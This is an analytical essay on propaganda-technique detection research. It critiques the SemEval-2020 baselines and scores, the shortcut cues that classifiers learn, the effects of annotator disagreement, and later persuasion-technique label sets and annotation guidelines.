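The baselines are a poor basis for comparing the difficulty of the two subtasks. The organisers nevertheless used them to conclude that span identification was easier, because every system beat the baseline, and that technique classification was "much more challenging", because some systems did not.

For spans, the baseline picks a random starting point and then a random length. Its recall of 0.16% means it covered the equivalent of about two of the 1,405 gold spans, so it must have marked almost nothing. A trivial system that marked every character of every article would do much better, with a recall of 100%. The average span length in the 2019 corpus suggests that about 14% of the text is marked, which would give this system a precision of about 14% and an F1 of about 25. Five of the 35 teams scored below that. The estimate is rough, because the test articles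 contain more marks and some marks overlap, but a baseline near 25 would have removed the contrast between the subtasks.

The baseline for techniques is a small statistical model that uses only the length of each passage. It scored 25.20 on the test set, and two of the 31 teams scored lower. One of them, Entropy, fell from 57.10 on the development set to 20.50 on the test set, so its test submission may have contained an error. The baseline isn't very strong. It scored 26.53 on the development set, where a team called SWEAT scored 30.57 with results that match those of a program that always answers "loaded language".

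The winning scores can't settle the question either. ApplicaAI's 63.74 is higher than Hitachi's 51.74, but they are calculated differently, and only ApplicaAI's system was given the correct passages.

The 2019 experiments provide a fairer test because Da San Martino and colleagues scored the same predictions in two ways. Their best system scored an F1 of 38.98 when only the position of the spans counted, and 22.58 when the label also had to match. Errors in position alone lost it more than half of the possible score, and requiring the right label removed about two fifths of the rest. The annotators had also disagreed mostly about which passages to mark. Finding the passages therefore seems to have been at least as hard as choosing the right label.

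### Scores for each technique

The published scores for individual techniques are easy to misread. The corrected table's columns, numbered 1 to 14, are in alphabetical order, as in the scoring program's output. But the caption refers readers to the order in which the paper defines the techniques, starting with loaded language. Anyone who followed it would mistake ApplicaAI's score of 48.15 for appeal to authority for its score on loaded language.

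The paper's text probably gives doubt another label's score when it describes doubt as the hardest technique, with a best result of 17.78 even when thirteen systems vote together. Once the columns are in the right order, both tables show a score of 56.23 for ApplicaAI on doubt. The length-only baseline confirms this order, because passages of doubt are unusually long and the baseline scores 29.14 on them, its second-best result.

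| Label | ApplicaAI | Best team | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 78.27 | 78.32 | 46.48 |
| Name calling, labeling | 75.80 | 76.68 | 0.00 |
| Flag-waving | 70.47 | 70.47 | 6.20 |
| Slogans | 58.97 | 58.97 | 0.00 |
| Repetition | 58.79 | 58.79 | 19.26 |
| Doubt | 56.23 | 63.43 | 29.14 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | 50.98 | 53.57 | 0.00 |
| Appeal to authority | 48.15 | 51.16 | 0.00 |
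| Appeal to fear/prejudice | 47.06 | 47.06 | 3.68 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | 39.22 | 42.55 | 0.00 |
| Exaggeration, minimization | 36.64 | 39.43 | 14.42 |
| Whataboutism, straw man, red herring | 28.13 | 28.57 | 0.00 |
| Causal oversimplification | 22.73 | 36.62 | 11.56 |
| Bandwagon, reductio ad Hitlerum | 8.33 | 28.57 | 0.00 |

ApplicaAI's macro average is 48.6, about fifteen points below its official score. The two common labels have the highest scores and the two merged labels have low scores for every team, as expected from the number of training examples. Frequency does not explain all the differences, since no team reached 40 on exaggeration, although it has more than three times as many annotations in the 2019 corpus as slogans. A likely reason is that judging exaggeration takes knowledge of the facts, while the wording is usually enough to identify a slogan.

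Teams' scores varied more on repetition than on any other common label. ApplicaAI and aschern scored above 55, and aschern had added a step that made its repetition labels more consistent. Many others scored around 20, including DiSaster, which had counted how often each passage occurred, so the count alone was evidently not enough for a high score.

Scores for the rarest labels are also unstable, because with so few examples a handful of passages can change a score greatly. ApplicaAI scored 80.00 on bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum in the development set but 8.33 in the test set.

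### What a score means when annotators disagree

If the gold labels are partly arbitrary, no system can reproduce them perfectly. Suppose an article has twenty borderline passages, and the annotators meet and accept ten of them for reasons that nobody could predict from the text. A system that marks all twenty has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67. One that marks ten at random has an F1 of about 50 on average. No strategy has a higher average F1 than marking all twenty, however well the system applies the definitions, but a detector that marks every borderline passage is of little use to readers.

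Passages that the annotators overlooked also limit scores. A system loses precision when it correctly marks one, and the more of them it finds, the more precision it loses. The expert review probably made this less common in the test set. A high score doesn't necessarily show that a program recognises the techniques, since it may have learned the habits of these annotators and websites instead.

A system may still agree with the gold labels more closely than an individual annotator does. Careless omissions tend to be scattered, so a system trained on thousands of examples may learn the team's usual standard without copying one person's lapses. How closely it can match the gold labels depends on how much of the annotators' disagreement is unpredictable, which the published figures do not show.

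The annotators' gamma of about 0.3 and Hitachi's F1 of 51.74 are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show that the machine beat the humans. Unlike F1, gamma subtracts the agreement that random marking would produce. The two measures also weight errors differently. In the earlier example of Anna and Ben, gamma was 0.73. Scoring Anna against Ben with the 2019 formulas gives a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.68. If Anna marks only "babies", gamma drops to 0.44 and F1 to 0.50. Gamma is higher than F1 in the first case and lower in the second, so there is no fixed rule for converting one into the other.

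A fair comparison would also score people with F1. This would be easy, because swapping two annotators only swaps precision and recall, so F1 is the same whichever annotator is treated as correct. The organisers did not publish such a score, but the counts of marks that remained after the meetings allow a very rough estimate. Taken at face value, they imply that two partners would score about 22 against each other, and that an average annotator would score about 62 against the gold labels.

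The first figure is probably too low, because the counts may treat near matches as misses, and the second is inflated, because the annotators helped to decide the gold labels. A newly trained annotator working alone on the same articles would presumably score between the two. Hitachi's winning score of 51.74 also falls within that range, so its system may have been well short of a trained person or already better than one.

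## What classifiers learn from the labels

A classifier can closely match the gold labels without using anything the definitions describe, because any pattern that correlates with a label can improve its score. For example, if most flag-waving passages name a country, the classifier can do well by looking for country names.

A classifier trained on these labels can go wrong in three ways. It may rely on a cue that merely happens to go with a label, such as the length of the passage. It may rely on the right cue for a label that is too broad. For example, loaded language is defined by emotional words, but accurate reports of disasters contain them too. It may also learn features peculiar to the websites in the corpus, which is easiest to see when every article from a website has the same label.

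### Recognising the outlet

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues suspected that earlier propaganda classifiers had learned to recognise topics and outlets. To test this, they kept the learning method simple and varied which features of the article it received. One set of features counted words and sequences of two or three words. Another counted sequences of three characters, which capture word endings and punctuation. Researchers often use these sequences to identify who wrote an anonymous text. Other sets measured readability, vocabulary richness, or properties such as sentiment.

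On new articles from outlets in the training set, the word-based classifier had an F1 of 75.55 and the character-based one 82.13. The researchers then split the outlets so that none appeared in both training and testing, with five propagandistic and 47 other outlets in each set. They also varied how many of the five propagandistic training outlets the classifier was trained on.

| Propagandistic outlets in training | Words only | Characters only | All features | All except words |
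|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | 35.01 | 10.27 | 35.89 |
| 2 | 11.36 | 50.20 | 26.05 | 52.01 |
| 3 | 23.24 | 57.73 | 38.35 | 59.48 |
| 4 | 34.83 | 62.04 | 46.79 | 63.51 |
| 5 | 44.75 | 64.45 | 53.36 | 65.61 |

A word-based classifier trained on one or two propagandistic outlets did worse than flagging every article in this test set, which would give an F1 of about 20. The last two columns are the best evidence for the researchers' suspicion. With five outlets, adding word counts to the other features lowered the classifier's F1 from 65.61 to 53.36, evidently because it learned patterns in the words that were specific to the training outlets. The improvement down each column is harder to interpret, because every added outlet also brought more articles.

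Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues concluded that style matters more than topic, but style can also identify an outlet. On Rashkin and colleagues' older corpus, which has two propagandistic websites, the character-based classifier scored 96.22 on familiar outlets. On new outlets it scored 52.51, hardly better than the word-based classifier's 50.68.

Testing on new outlets also can't rule out that the classifier has learned another trait the propagandistic sites share. Most of the ten belong to the American right, and they may publish more opinion than the other 94. The Proppy website gave a score of 0.95 to a Fox News opinion column on the aftermath of the 2018 Trump–Putin meeting in Helsinki, 0.282 to a Sky News article about the meeting, and 0.323 to one from HuffPost. A program that had only learned to tell columns from reports might have ranked the three the same way.

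Later researchers sometimes used Proppy without these reservations. *A Second Pandemic?* (2021), a study of fake news about Covid-19 vaccines in Qatar, machine-translated Arabic content into English, ran Proppy on it and quoted an F1 of 82.89. That score was measured on articles from outlets in Proppy's training data, and translation changes the word endings and punctuation that the character counts depend on. *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (2021) describes a sentence-level detector that takes Proppy's score for the whole article as one of its inputs, so a judgement about the outlet can affect how the detector classifies a single sentence.

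Outlet labels also miss a great deal. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and decided whether each supported a particular Russian propaganda narrative, such as the claim that Western sanctions mainly hurt Europe. Of these, 388 did. A merged blocklist of known Russian propaganda sites missed most of the 388, partly because around a fifth of the pages from news outlets of all kinds supported a narrative.

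Labelling passages removes the simplest version of this shortcut. The labelled word "babies" and the unlabelled words around it come from the same Personal Liberty article, so recognising the outlet's style does not help a program tell them apart. The program must still use something in the passage, but it may not be what the annotators were looking for.

### Emotional words

Loaded language is the most common label, and programs find it mainly by its vocabulary. *Understanding BERT Performance in Propaganda Analysis* (Hua, 2019) examined a system that came third of 25 in the 2019 sentence-level competition. Hua gave the system each word and two-word phrase in the corpus on its own and listed those it rated most likely to be propaganda. They included "devastating", "vile", "coward", "hysterical nonsense" and "monstrous fraud".

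Hua also tried Perspective, a tool for detecting online harassment that scores text for qualities such as toxicity, insult and profanity. A simple classifier using only those scores reached an F1 of 57 on the development set, compared with 66 for the BERT system and 47 for a classifier using only sentence length. Measuring rudeness was therefore enough to match much of the BERT system's performance.

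Emotional wording is largely the right cue, since the definition requires words with strong emotional implications, and "vile" has them. Treating the result as evidence of propaganda is the problem. Hua's system gave a probability of 0.85 to "Devastating news for America's intelligence", the headline of an opinion piece in the *Washington Post*. Hua concedes that flagging opinion pieces may be what the task intends. Better training would not help, since a program that applied the definition perfectly could flag the same headline. The system's predictions also did not change when Hua presented a sentence as a quotation. The annotators had marked quoted slogans and insults too, so the system was following its training labels.

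Emotion is much less useful for telling one technique from another. Li and Xiao (2020), in *syrapropa at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, added scores for the emotional intensity of words to BERT, and its F1 on technique classification fell from 57.95 to 47.81. They suggest that emotion doesn't distinguish the fourteen techniques because too many of them appeal to it.

Li and Xiao did better with cues they wrote by hand. Their program checked whether a passage contained a superlative (for exaggeration), began with a question word or a verb like "is" or "can" (for doubt), or began with a hashtag or "we will" (for slogans). For red herrings, it looked for remarks in brackets and clauses starting with "who is". Combined with passage length, word statistics and a check for repetition, these cues gave an F1 of 54.75, only about three points below plain BERT.

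Questions are a better cue for doubt than brackets are for red herrings. A question is a natural way to express doubt, and the program will mark both fair questions and insinuations because the definition of doubt covers both. Brackets are only incidentally linked to red herrings, because writers put some asides in them. A detector that relies on brackets will flag harmless asides and miss any red herring in the main text.

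### The length of the passage

The technique classification task gives systems the exact boundaries that the annotators chose, so a system can use a passage's length to help identify the technique. In the training data, passages labelled repetition average 18 characters and those labelled doubt average 125, so a system can learn that a single word is unlikely to be labelled doubt.

A passage's length alone predicts the technique poorly, as the organisers' weak baseline showed, but it helps when combined with other cues. In *BPGC at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Patil, Singh and Agarwal (2020) tried a range of hand-made features, including parts of speech, sentiment, topic and the number of exclamation marks. They kept only those that contributed most, which were word sequences, character sequences and the passage's length in characters. The aschern team, which came second in the subtask, also gave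 its classifier the length.

The length of a marked span partly reflects the technique, since citing an authority takes more words than insulting someone. It also reflects the instruction to mark as little text as possible. In ordinary use, nobody supplies the span boundaries, so a program has to rely on its own predictions. If it extends "babies" to "acted like babies at the SOTU", it changes the span's length, which it depends on as a clue to identify the technique. The official scores for technique classification do not include such errors.

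### Countries, religions and parties

Flag-waving is easier to recognise than its frequency suggests. It makes up only 4% of the training passages, but Kranzlein, Behzad and Goharian (2020), in *Team DoNotDistribute at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, scored 53.8 on it, their third-best result. They attribute this to its small vocabulary of nationalistic terms. Da San Martino and colleagues report that the UNTLing team similarly found information about names particularly useful for flag-waving and loaded language, but this is weaker evidence because UNTLing's system finished 27th.

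In *DUTH at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Bairaktaris, Symeonidis and Arampatzis (2020) of the Democritus University of Thrace discuss a flag-waving passage that contrasts America with the Soviet Union, Iran and Riyadh. They argue that the Soviet Union and Iran are interchangeable when identifying the technique. They therefore replaced 255 country names with the tag NATION, and similarly replaced 35 religious words, 23 political words and 41 slogans with tags. BERT's F1 on the development set rose from 51.14 to 57.85.

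The tags account for only part of the improvement. Removing numbers, punctuation and symbols and lowercasing the text raised F1 to 56.44 without any tags. The remaining difference is about fifteen of the 1,063 development passages, and combining the two methods gave a lower score than either alone. Still, the result suggests that the classifier performed no worse without information about which country a passage named.

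Names matter less for finding suspicious sentences. In *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020) removed all proper nouns from annotated PTC sentences, and a simple classifier's F1 fell only from 67.7 to 65.9. For a collection of tweets, it fell from 81.7 to 76.2.

Mentions of nations are a doubtful cue for detecting flag-waving. The definition requires a writer to play on national feeling in order to promote something, and a report on a trade agreement can name six countries without doing so. This mistake rarely shows up in the classification subtask, because every passage in it uses some propaganda technique.

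### Repetition

Repetition is the clearest case of a label that a program cannot learn from the passage alone. Kranzlein and colleagues' classifier used only the passage and scored 19.4 on repetition, although it is the third most common technique. Most of the training examples of repetition are single words. If "Satan" has that label in one article, such a program may learn to label the word as repetition wherever it occurs.

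Several teams therefore looked at the rest of the article, as DiSaster did with its fragment counts. Solomon called a fragment a repetition if its similarity to the surrounding text passed a threshold that depended on the fragment's length. Li and Xiao recorded whether a fragment occurred more than four times. Using this and their other hand-made cues, they scored 67 on repetition in the development set, compared with 25 for BERT.

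They then added a correction for passages that the program had labelled as repetition but that occurred fewer than three times. The correction relabelled pairs of nouns as name calling, and single adjectives or nouns as loaded language. This raised the score on repetition further, but the correction does not check whether the words are insulting or emotional.

On the test set, in the original scoring, syrapropa's score on repetition fell to 30.77 and DiSaster's fell from 47.11 to 20.44, while Solomon reached 42.53. One likely reason for the low scores is that an insult that occurs five times in an article is both name calling and repetition, but the gold label often records only one of them, so counting occurrences can't show which label was recorded.

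### From development to test data

The fall on repetition was part of a wider drop in scores from the development set to the test set in 2020. The sharpest fall was in span identification, where syrapropa ranked first on the development set with an F1 of 53.40 but 25th on the test set with 36.20, both in the original scoring. PALI fell from second place to eighteenth, and from 52.35 to 40.57. Da San Martino and colleagues suggest overfitting, meaning that the systems had adapted too closely to the articles used to build them. Teams could submit to the development leaderboard as often as they liked and see their scores, which made it easy to keep changes that happened to suit those 75 articles.

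A programming error is a simpler explanation for about half of syrapropa's fall. Li and Xiao report that their program miscalculated where passages ended, which produced an unreasonably high recall (80.80) on the development set. They withdrew their development score of 53.40. After the correction, the type of model they list for the test set scored 44.76 on the development set, so the fall was closer to nine points than seventeen. This comparison is still approximate because they also suspected overfitting and revised their models after the competition. Kranzlein and colleagues had meanwhile published the faulty score in their own paper as the best result to compare with.

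The other explanation is the extra expert review of the test labels, which should lower recall and raise precision. Of the 35 teams with test scores, 34 had higher precision on the test set than on the development set, and 33 had lower recall. Overfitting alone would not be expected to raise precision.

Overfitting may explain why some teams' scores fell much further than others' did, while Hitachi's F1 rose slightly, from 50.12 to 51.55. But a system that marks little text would also lose more recall than others when the gold labels cover more text, so the uneven losses do not prove overfitting.

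In technique classification, ApplicaAI's overall score fell from 70.46 to 62.07, but its scores on the two most common labels hardly changed. Its score on exaggeration fell from 60.93 to 33.59, and the next two teams, aschern and Hitachi, also lost more than twenty points on that label. Three separately built systems are unlikely to have overfitted the same technique to the same extent, so the test articles or the experts' idea of exaggeration probably differed. Scoring the systems against the test labels from before the review would check this directly, but Da San Martino and colleagues report only scores against the final labels.

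### Other kinds of text

The organisers took the new articles in the 2020 test set from the same outlets as the training articles, so the competition scores do not show how a system would do on an outlet it had never seen, the situation that had caused problems for Proppy. LTIatCMU, which came fourth in span identification, further trained its language model on 10,000 articles from propaganda websites and found that this helped considerably. The model may have learned more about persuasion, or more about the writing style of such websites.

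Wang and colleagues tested transfer by training classifiers on PTC sentences, half of which contained a technique, and running them on other material without further training. The next table gives the results for the model they designed to transfer well. Each test set was about half propaganda by the researchers' labels, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of about 50 and an F1 of about 67.

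| Test material | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles labelled by outlet | 51.1 | 99.4 | 67.5 |
| Whole speeches | 51.1 | 100.0 | 67.6 |
| Sentences from speeches | 47.6 | 76.2 | 58.6 |
| Tweets | 57.0 | 72.3 | 63.7 |

The same model had an F1 of 71.8 on PTC sentences. On these four tests it did at best trivially better than a program that flags everything, although Wang and colleagues describe many of their transfer results as reasonably good. The model flagged every speech and almost every article, probably because a long text nearly always contains something that resembles a technique. Its precision was clearly better than chance only on tweets.

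The test labels may be partly at fault. The speeches are by Joseph Goebbels, Winston Churchill, Donald Trump and Barack Obama, and the researchers label them by speaker, much as outlet labelling labels articles by publisher. They count everything by Goebbels and Trump as more propagandistic than everything by Churchill and Obama. Churchill used plenty of loaded language, and a detector that correctly marked it would lose precision. The propagandistic tweets come from a Russian influence operation in 2016 and the ordinary ones from June 2009, so a program could separate many of them by subject alone.

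*PropaInsight* (2024) reports a more encouraging experiment with three sets of texts, on war, politics and general news. Models trained on one set improved after further training on the other two. This suggests that techniques have something in common across subjects, but the models had already seen examples from the field they were tested on. A newspaper that applied a PTC-trained detector to its own pages would not have that advantage.

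### Left and right

None of these experiments establishes whether trained detectors flag one political side more often than they should. Wang and colleagues' work on speeches comes closest, but it pools Trump and Obama with Goebbels and Churchill. The question matters in practice because *Prta* (2020), a public system that marks techniques in news articles, also displays totals for outlets grouped by political ideology. If a detector recognised insults from the right more reliably than insults from the left, the totals would make the right look worse even if both sides were equally abusive.

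The PTC gives some reason to expect this, since it contains many articles from hard-right websites and few from which a program could learn how hard-left websites insult people. However, the unmarked sentences mostly come from the same right-wing sites, so the training data also contains a lot of right-wing vocabulary without a label. These two effects work in opposite directions. Measuring which is larger would require comparable articles from both sides, with separate counts of false alarms and missed passages for each side.

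An easier check would be to swap the parties' names. A detector should treat "Democrats acted like babies" and "Republicans acted like babies" alike. DUTH's method would ensure this if its list covered both names, because the classifier would receive both sentences as "POLITICS acted like babies". Swapping names would not help with "lefties", which has no exact counterpart.

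## Later label sets and the move from "propaganda" to "persuasion"

The SemEval-2020 organisers merged or dropped the rarest techniques to reach fourteen labels. Most later projects separated the merged labels and added new ones. They also extended the list's use from American websites to memes, tweets and parliamentary material. Many stopped calling the items propaganda techniques, usually without saying why.

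The first of the later label sets was for memes, here meaning photographs with a short caption. In *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) collected 950 memes from 26 public Facebook groups and labelled them with 22 techniques. These were the eighteen techniques of 2019 as separate labels, plus smears, glittering generalities, transfer and appeal to strong emotions. Transfer and appeal to strong emotions apply only to pictures. Annotators labelled each caption by itself and then the whole meme. They found smears in 263 captions but in 602 memes, so a program that processes only the text cannot find more than half of them. The rare techniques restored as separate labels were still rare, with bandwagon, obfuscation and red herring appearing in five captions each.

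In 2022 Firoj Alam and colleagues ran a competition on detecting 20 techniques in Arabic tweets. *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) made the most thorough revision, arranging 23 techniques in six groups and applying them to articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) added false equivalence and appeal to pity for a competition on parliamentary debates and social media in five Slavic languages. It also describes DIPROMATS, a pair of competitions in 2023 and 2024 that used 15 techniques to label tweets by Chinese, Russian, American and European Union authorities.

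Ukrainian researchers made a much shorter list, with ten techniques according to an abstract in the *Proceedings of the Fourth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Workshop (UNLP 2025)* (2025). Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi (2025), in *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation*, had media experts label 9,557 posts from Ukrainian channels on the messaging app Telegram. The longest list, from Germany, is in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*. Menzner and Leidner (2026) examined 26,464 sentences from news collections, user submissions and their own browsing, and identified 38 types of media bias in six families.

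| Year | Material | Labels | Name for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | English memes | 22 | Persuasion techniques |
| 2022 | Arabic tweets | 20 | Propaganda techniques |
| 2023 | News in six languages | 23 | Persuasion techniques |
| 2023–24 | Tweets by diplomats and governments | 15 | Propaganda techniques |
| 2025 | Slavic parliaments and social media | 25 | Persuasion techniques |
| 2025 | Ukrainian Telegram posts | 10 | Manipulation techniques |
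| 2026 | Single sentences, mostly news | 38 | Bias types and propaganda techniques |

A 2026 corpus of Indian news labels 20 techniques. The lists are not converging on a number, but most of them derive from the 18 techniques of 2019. The 2023 version most clearly shows what its makers thought was wrong with the original.

### The six groups

The first question in the 2019 flowchart was whether a passage contained a fallacy or an emotional appeal. Piskorski and colleagues instead sort passages by their role in an argument. The table shows new techniques in italics. Its last column gives the average F1 score for each group's techniques, from a model that had to find and name them sentence by sentence. These scores run from 0 to 1, so .357 is equivalent to 35.7 on the 2020 competition's scale.

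| Group | Role of the passage | Techniques | Share of spans | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person or body instead of the topic | Name calling, guilt by association, doubt, *appeal to hypocrisy*, *questioning the reputation* | 39.8% | .357 |
| Manipulative wording | Affects readers through loaded, vague or exaggerated words | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration, repetition | 36.3% | .204 |
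| Justification | Backs a claim with an appeal | Flag-waving, authority, popularity, fear, *values* | 12.0% | .298 |
| Call | Urges readers to act or think in some way | Slogans, conversation killer, *appeal to time* | 5.4% | .295 |
| Simplification | Oversimplifies causes, consequences or choices | Causal oversimplification, false dilemma, *consequential oversimplification* | 4.4% | .211 |
| Distraction | Draws attention away from the topic | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism | 2.2% | .046 |

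Several old techniques have plainer names here. Bandwagon became appeal to popularity, and reductio ad Hitlerum became guilt by association. According to the European Commission guidelines that Piskorski and colleagues wrote for the annotators, the names changed because people kept misunderstanding ones like "red herring", and many relied on a technique's name without checking its definition. The guidelines also let annotators mark a passage with the name of a group of techniques when they are sure, for example, that it attacks a reputation but not which label in the group fits.

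Some definitions became stricter. A justification now needs both a claim and an appeal that supports it, so merely mentioning the nation or something frightening is not enough. If annotators follow this, country names should be a poorer cue for flag-waving than they were in 2020. Doubt now applies only when the writer questions somebody's qualities instead of making a proper argument about the topic. This partly addresses the complaint that the 2019 definition covered fair scrutiny, although the old example, "Is he ready to be the Mayor?", remains.

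Other definitions are very broad. Appeal to authority explicitly includes real experts as well as bogus ones, as long as the tone of the passage relies on the authority's weight. Annotators therefore don't have to decide who is an expert, but the label also covers some sound arguments. One of the French examples of appeal to values is a sentence calling Vladimir Putin's offensive unacceptable under international law. The audience may value international law, but it is also the most obvious standard for judging whether a war is acceptable.

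"Questioning the reputation" means making strong negative claims about somebody's character, whether or not the claims are true. The guidelines describe it as a specific type of "doubt", although doubt concerns competence and credibility more than morals. The two labels often overlap in the corpus, so the researchers concluded that they are hard to tell apart.

Consequential oversimplification covers slippery-slope arguments, which predict a chain of consequences that "appear to be ludicrous". In one example from the guidelines, women wanting the vote leads to women wanting to be doctors and lawyers, and then combat soldiers. Women did go on to do all three, so the fault lay in treating the prediction as a reason to refuse them the vote.

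### Whataboutism in two

The 2019 definition of whataboutism combined a charge of hypocrisy with a change of subject. Piskorski and colleagues write in the text of their paper that they separated the two, moving the charge of hypocrisy to a new label, appeal to hypocrisy, and leaving only the distraction under whataboutism. But the figure that defines all 23 techniques in the same paper still describes whataboutism as an attempt to discredit an opponent's position "by charging them with hypocrisy". Dimitrov and colleagues used the same wording in 2021, so it is probably left over from the older definition. Anyone who worked from the figure alone would have two labels for the same accusation.

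An appendix to the paper repeats the old definition and then tries to distinguish appeal to hypocrisy from whataboutism. Appeal to hypocrisy attacks a reputation by pointing out double standards on the same or a closely related topic, while whataboutism brings in something irrelevant. In the examples, the label depends heavily on how one describes the topic. Asking how somebody who drives a big SUV and flies to Bali can tell others to eat less meat is an appeal to hypocrisy, presumably because meat, cars and flights all add to a carbon footprint. When a country answers criticism of its human rights record by mentioning American slavery, that is whataboutism. But slavery is also a human rights matter, so somebody who took the topic to be human rights could label the reply an appeal to hypocrisy.

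The guidelines also illustrate hypocrisy with a president who tells others to resign after a failure but stays in office himself. Their example of whataboutism is the sentence "This president, which wasn't even elected, is not able to handle this crisis". That sentence contains no charge of hypocrisy, so it fits the paper's text but contradicts its figure. It would also fit the doubt label.

In the finished corpus, annotators applied appeal to hypocrisy 1,013 times and whataboutism 170 times. In the older English articles, which the researchers adjusted to the new scheme, the counts are 53 and 20, so most of what the 2019 annotators called whataboutism was probably a charge of hypocrisy. The 2020 organisers said they merged whataboutism with straw man and red herring because all three change the subject. That reason is weaker if most of the whataboutism examples were charges of hypocrisy.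 The split left the model almost unable to detect whataboutism, with an F1 of .060, compared with .295 for appeal to hypocrisy.

### "Russian invasion"

Annotators had to leave doubtful passages unmarked. They were also told not to let their own opinions of the topic influence them, not to check facts, and not to use outside knowledge to decide whether a passage contained a technique. The guidelines explain that fact-checking is banned because a true claim can still contain a persuasion technique. The ban evidently needed enforcing, because annotators with a background in journalism or fact-checking kept treating the job as verification. They marked passages as simplification because relevant information was missing, when the project wanted them to look for certain logical patterns.

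The rules help people with different knowledge reach the same answer. They do not fit every definition, because identifying exaggeration or causal oversimplification still requires knowing the facts, as it did in 2019.

The strangest example is "Russian invasion of Ukraine", where annotators were to mark only the first two words as loaded language. According to Piskorski and colleagues, "invasion" can be loaded by itself, and "Russian" adds to the emotion but "of Ukraine" does not.

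This is clear enough as a lesson in choosing boundaries, but it is hard to accept as a judgement about language. Russia sent its army into Ukraine in February 2022, "invasion" is the ordinary word for that, and "Russian" identifies the army. *Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025), a paper on detecting manipulation in Ukrainian Telegram posts, uses "the 2022 Russian Invasion of Ukraine" in its subtitle, plainly as the name of an event.

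The example is a bare phrase with no argument around it, so an annotator who learned from it would mark a wire-service report as readily as an editorial. The phrase must also have come up constantly, since the war was the most common topic in the corpus, with 414 articles. A defender of the example could say that a label is not an accusation of falsehood, and that the definition of loaded language excludes plain news reports because the writer must use strong words to convince an audience that an argument is valid. But the example does not show annotators that requirement.

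The ban on outside knowledge makes this worse. The Russian government's term, "special military operation", has no emotional charge, and an annotator would have to know what the army was doing in Ukraine to mark it as minimisation or obfuscation. An annotator who applied the rules strictly would therefore label the accurate description but not the euphemism. The guidelines include the term in a sample sentence attributed to Putin, but they label that sentence only as appeal to fear, because of the threat it describes.

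The guidelines contrast Putin's sentence with one in which a critic observes that he is using fear to justify the operation. They label the critic's sentence as an attack on reputation. A journalist who points out a persuasion technique, as the detector is meant to do, is therefore labelled as using one herself. The corpus paper tells annotators to judge quotations from the speaker's perspective, not the journalist's. This determines how to label a quoted slogan, but the label does not record that the slogan is a quotation.

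### The corpus and the annotators' agreement

The 2023 corpus has 1,612 articles and more than 37,000 spans, about four times as many as the PTC. It includes the PTC's 536 English articles. The others date from 2020 to mid-2022 and come from mainstream and "alternative" media of various political leanings, so the corpus depends much less on a few American websites. It is still not a sample of ordinary news, because the researchers looked for articles that used many techniques. They found that searching for texts that supported or attacked polarising people worked better than searching the most extreme outlets. They classed 1,152 of the articles as opinion and only 337 as reporting.

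The English part also differs from the rest for reasons unrelated to the language. Four of the five new labels have no English spans because nobody went back to the English articles to mark them. A program trained on the whole corpus therefore learns that appeals to values occur in French but never in English. Repetition, by contrast, is overrepresented in English, which has 922 of its 1,289 spans but only a third of the articles. This is more likely because the two groups of annotators marked repetition differently than because American writers repeat themselves more.

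About 40 people annotated the corpus. At least two marked each article independently, and a more experienced annotator, the curator, then settled the differences with them. Before this step, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like gamma, is corrected for chance, and got .342, against a recommended minimum of .667. They point out that this reflects the difficulty of curation more than the quality of the final labels, which is fair, since the annotators and curator discussed the labels a good deal more before finalizing them.

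They also ranked the annotators by how closely each matched the final labels. Alpha was .415 among the half that matched most closely and .250 among the rest. Italian was the only language with two curators, who reached .588, which the paper describes as close to the recommended value. The higher agreement between experienced people is encouraging, but the project had chosen its curators partly by their agreement scores, assuming that annotators who agreed with others would suit the role. People selected this way will tend to agree with each other, and the figure covers only one pair in one language.

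The curators then sorted all the marked passages alphabetically in spreadsheets and checked whether similar wording had similar labels. The researchers consider this step essential. It removes careless inconsistencies and presumably makes the labels easier for a program to learn. It may also remove differences that depended on context, although the guidelines allow different labels where the context clearly calls for them.

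### How finely to label

A detector's score depends heavily on how much detail it has to get right. Piskorski and colleagues trained a model on the 23 labels and scored the same predictions at several levels. A token is a word or part of a word. The figures are micro-averaged F1:

| What the model must get right | By paragraph | By sentence | By token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether any technique is present | .827 | .669 | .570 |
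| Which of the six groups | .593 | .448 | .320 |
| Which of the 23 techniques | .382 | .351 | .249 |

The same system scores .827 when it has to find paragraphs that contain any technique, and .249 when it has to find the exact words that use a particular one. A model trained only to tell technique from no technique scored .780 on the paragraph task, so training on the names of the techniques helps even when the task doesn't require naming them.

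In the researchers' results, the score is .249 when a system must give both the exact position and the name of a technique. It rises to .382 when the exact position isn't required and to .570 when the name isn't required. The researchers infer that pinpointing a technique is harder than classifying it, but these figures fit the opposite conclusion at least as well. Both comparisons are imperfect, because broad categories make it easier to be right by luck.

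Chance also affects the figure of .827, which the researchers regard as good enough for real use, such as picking out paragraphs for a human analyst. An average article in the corpus has 24 paragraphs and about as many marked spans, so a program that flagged every paragraph would often be right. The third column of the next table gives the F1 of a program that flags everything, calculated from counts published by the 2025 Slavic competition.

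| Language | Paragraphs with a technique | Flagging everything | Best detection | Best naming (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 46% | .63 | .96 | .36 |
| Polish | 63% | .78 | .90 | .32 |
| Bulgarian | 54% | .70 | .88 | .32 |
| Russian | 75% | .86 | .87 | .21 |
| Slovene | 32% | .49 | .86 | .26 |

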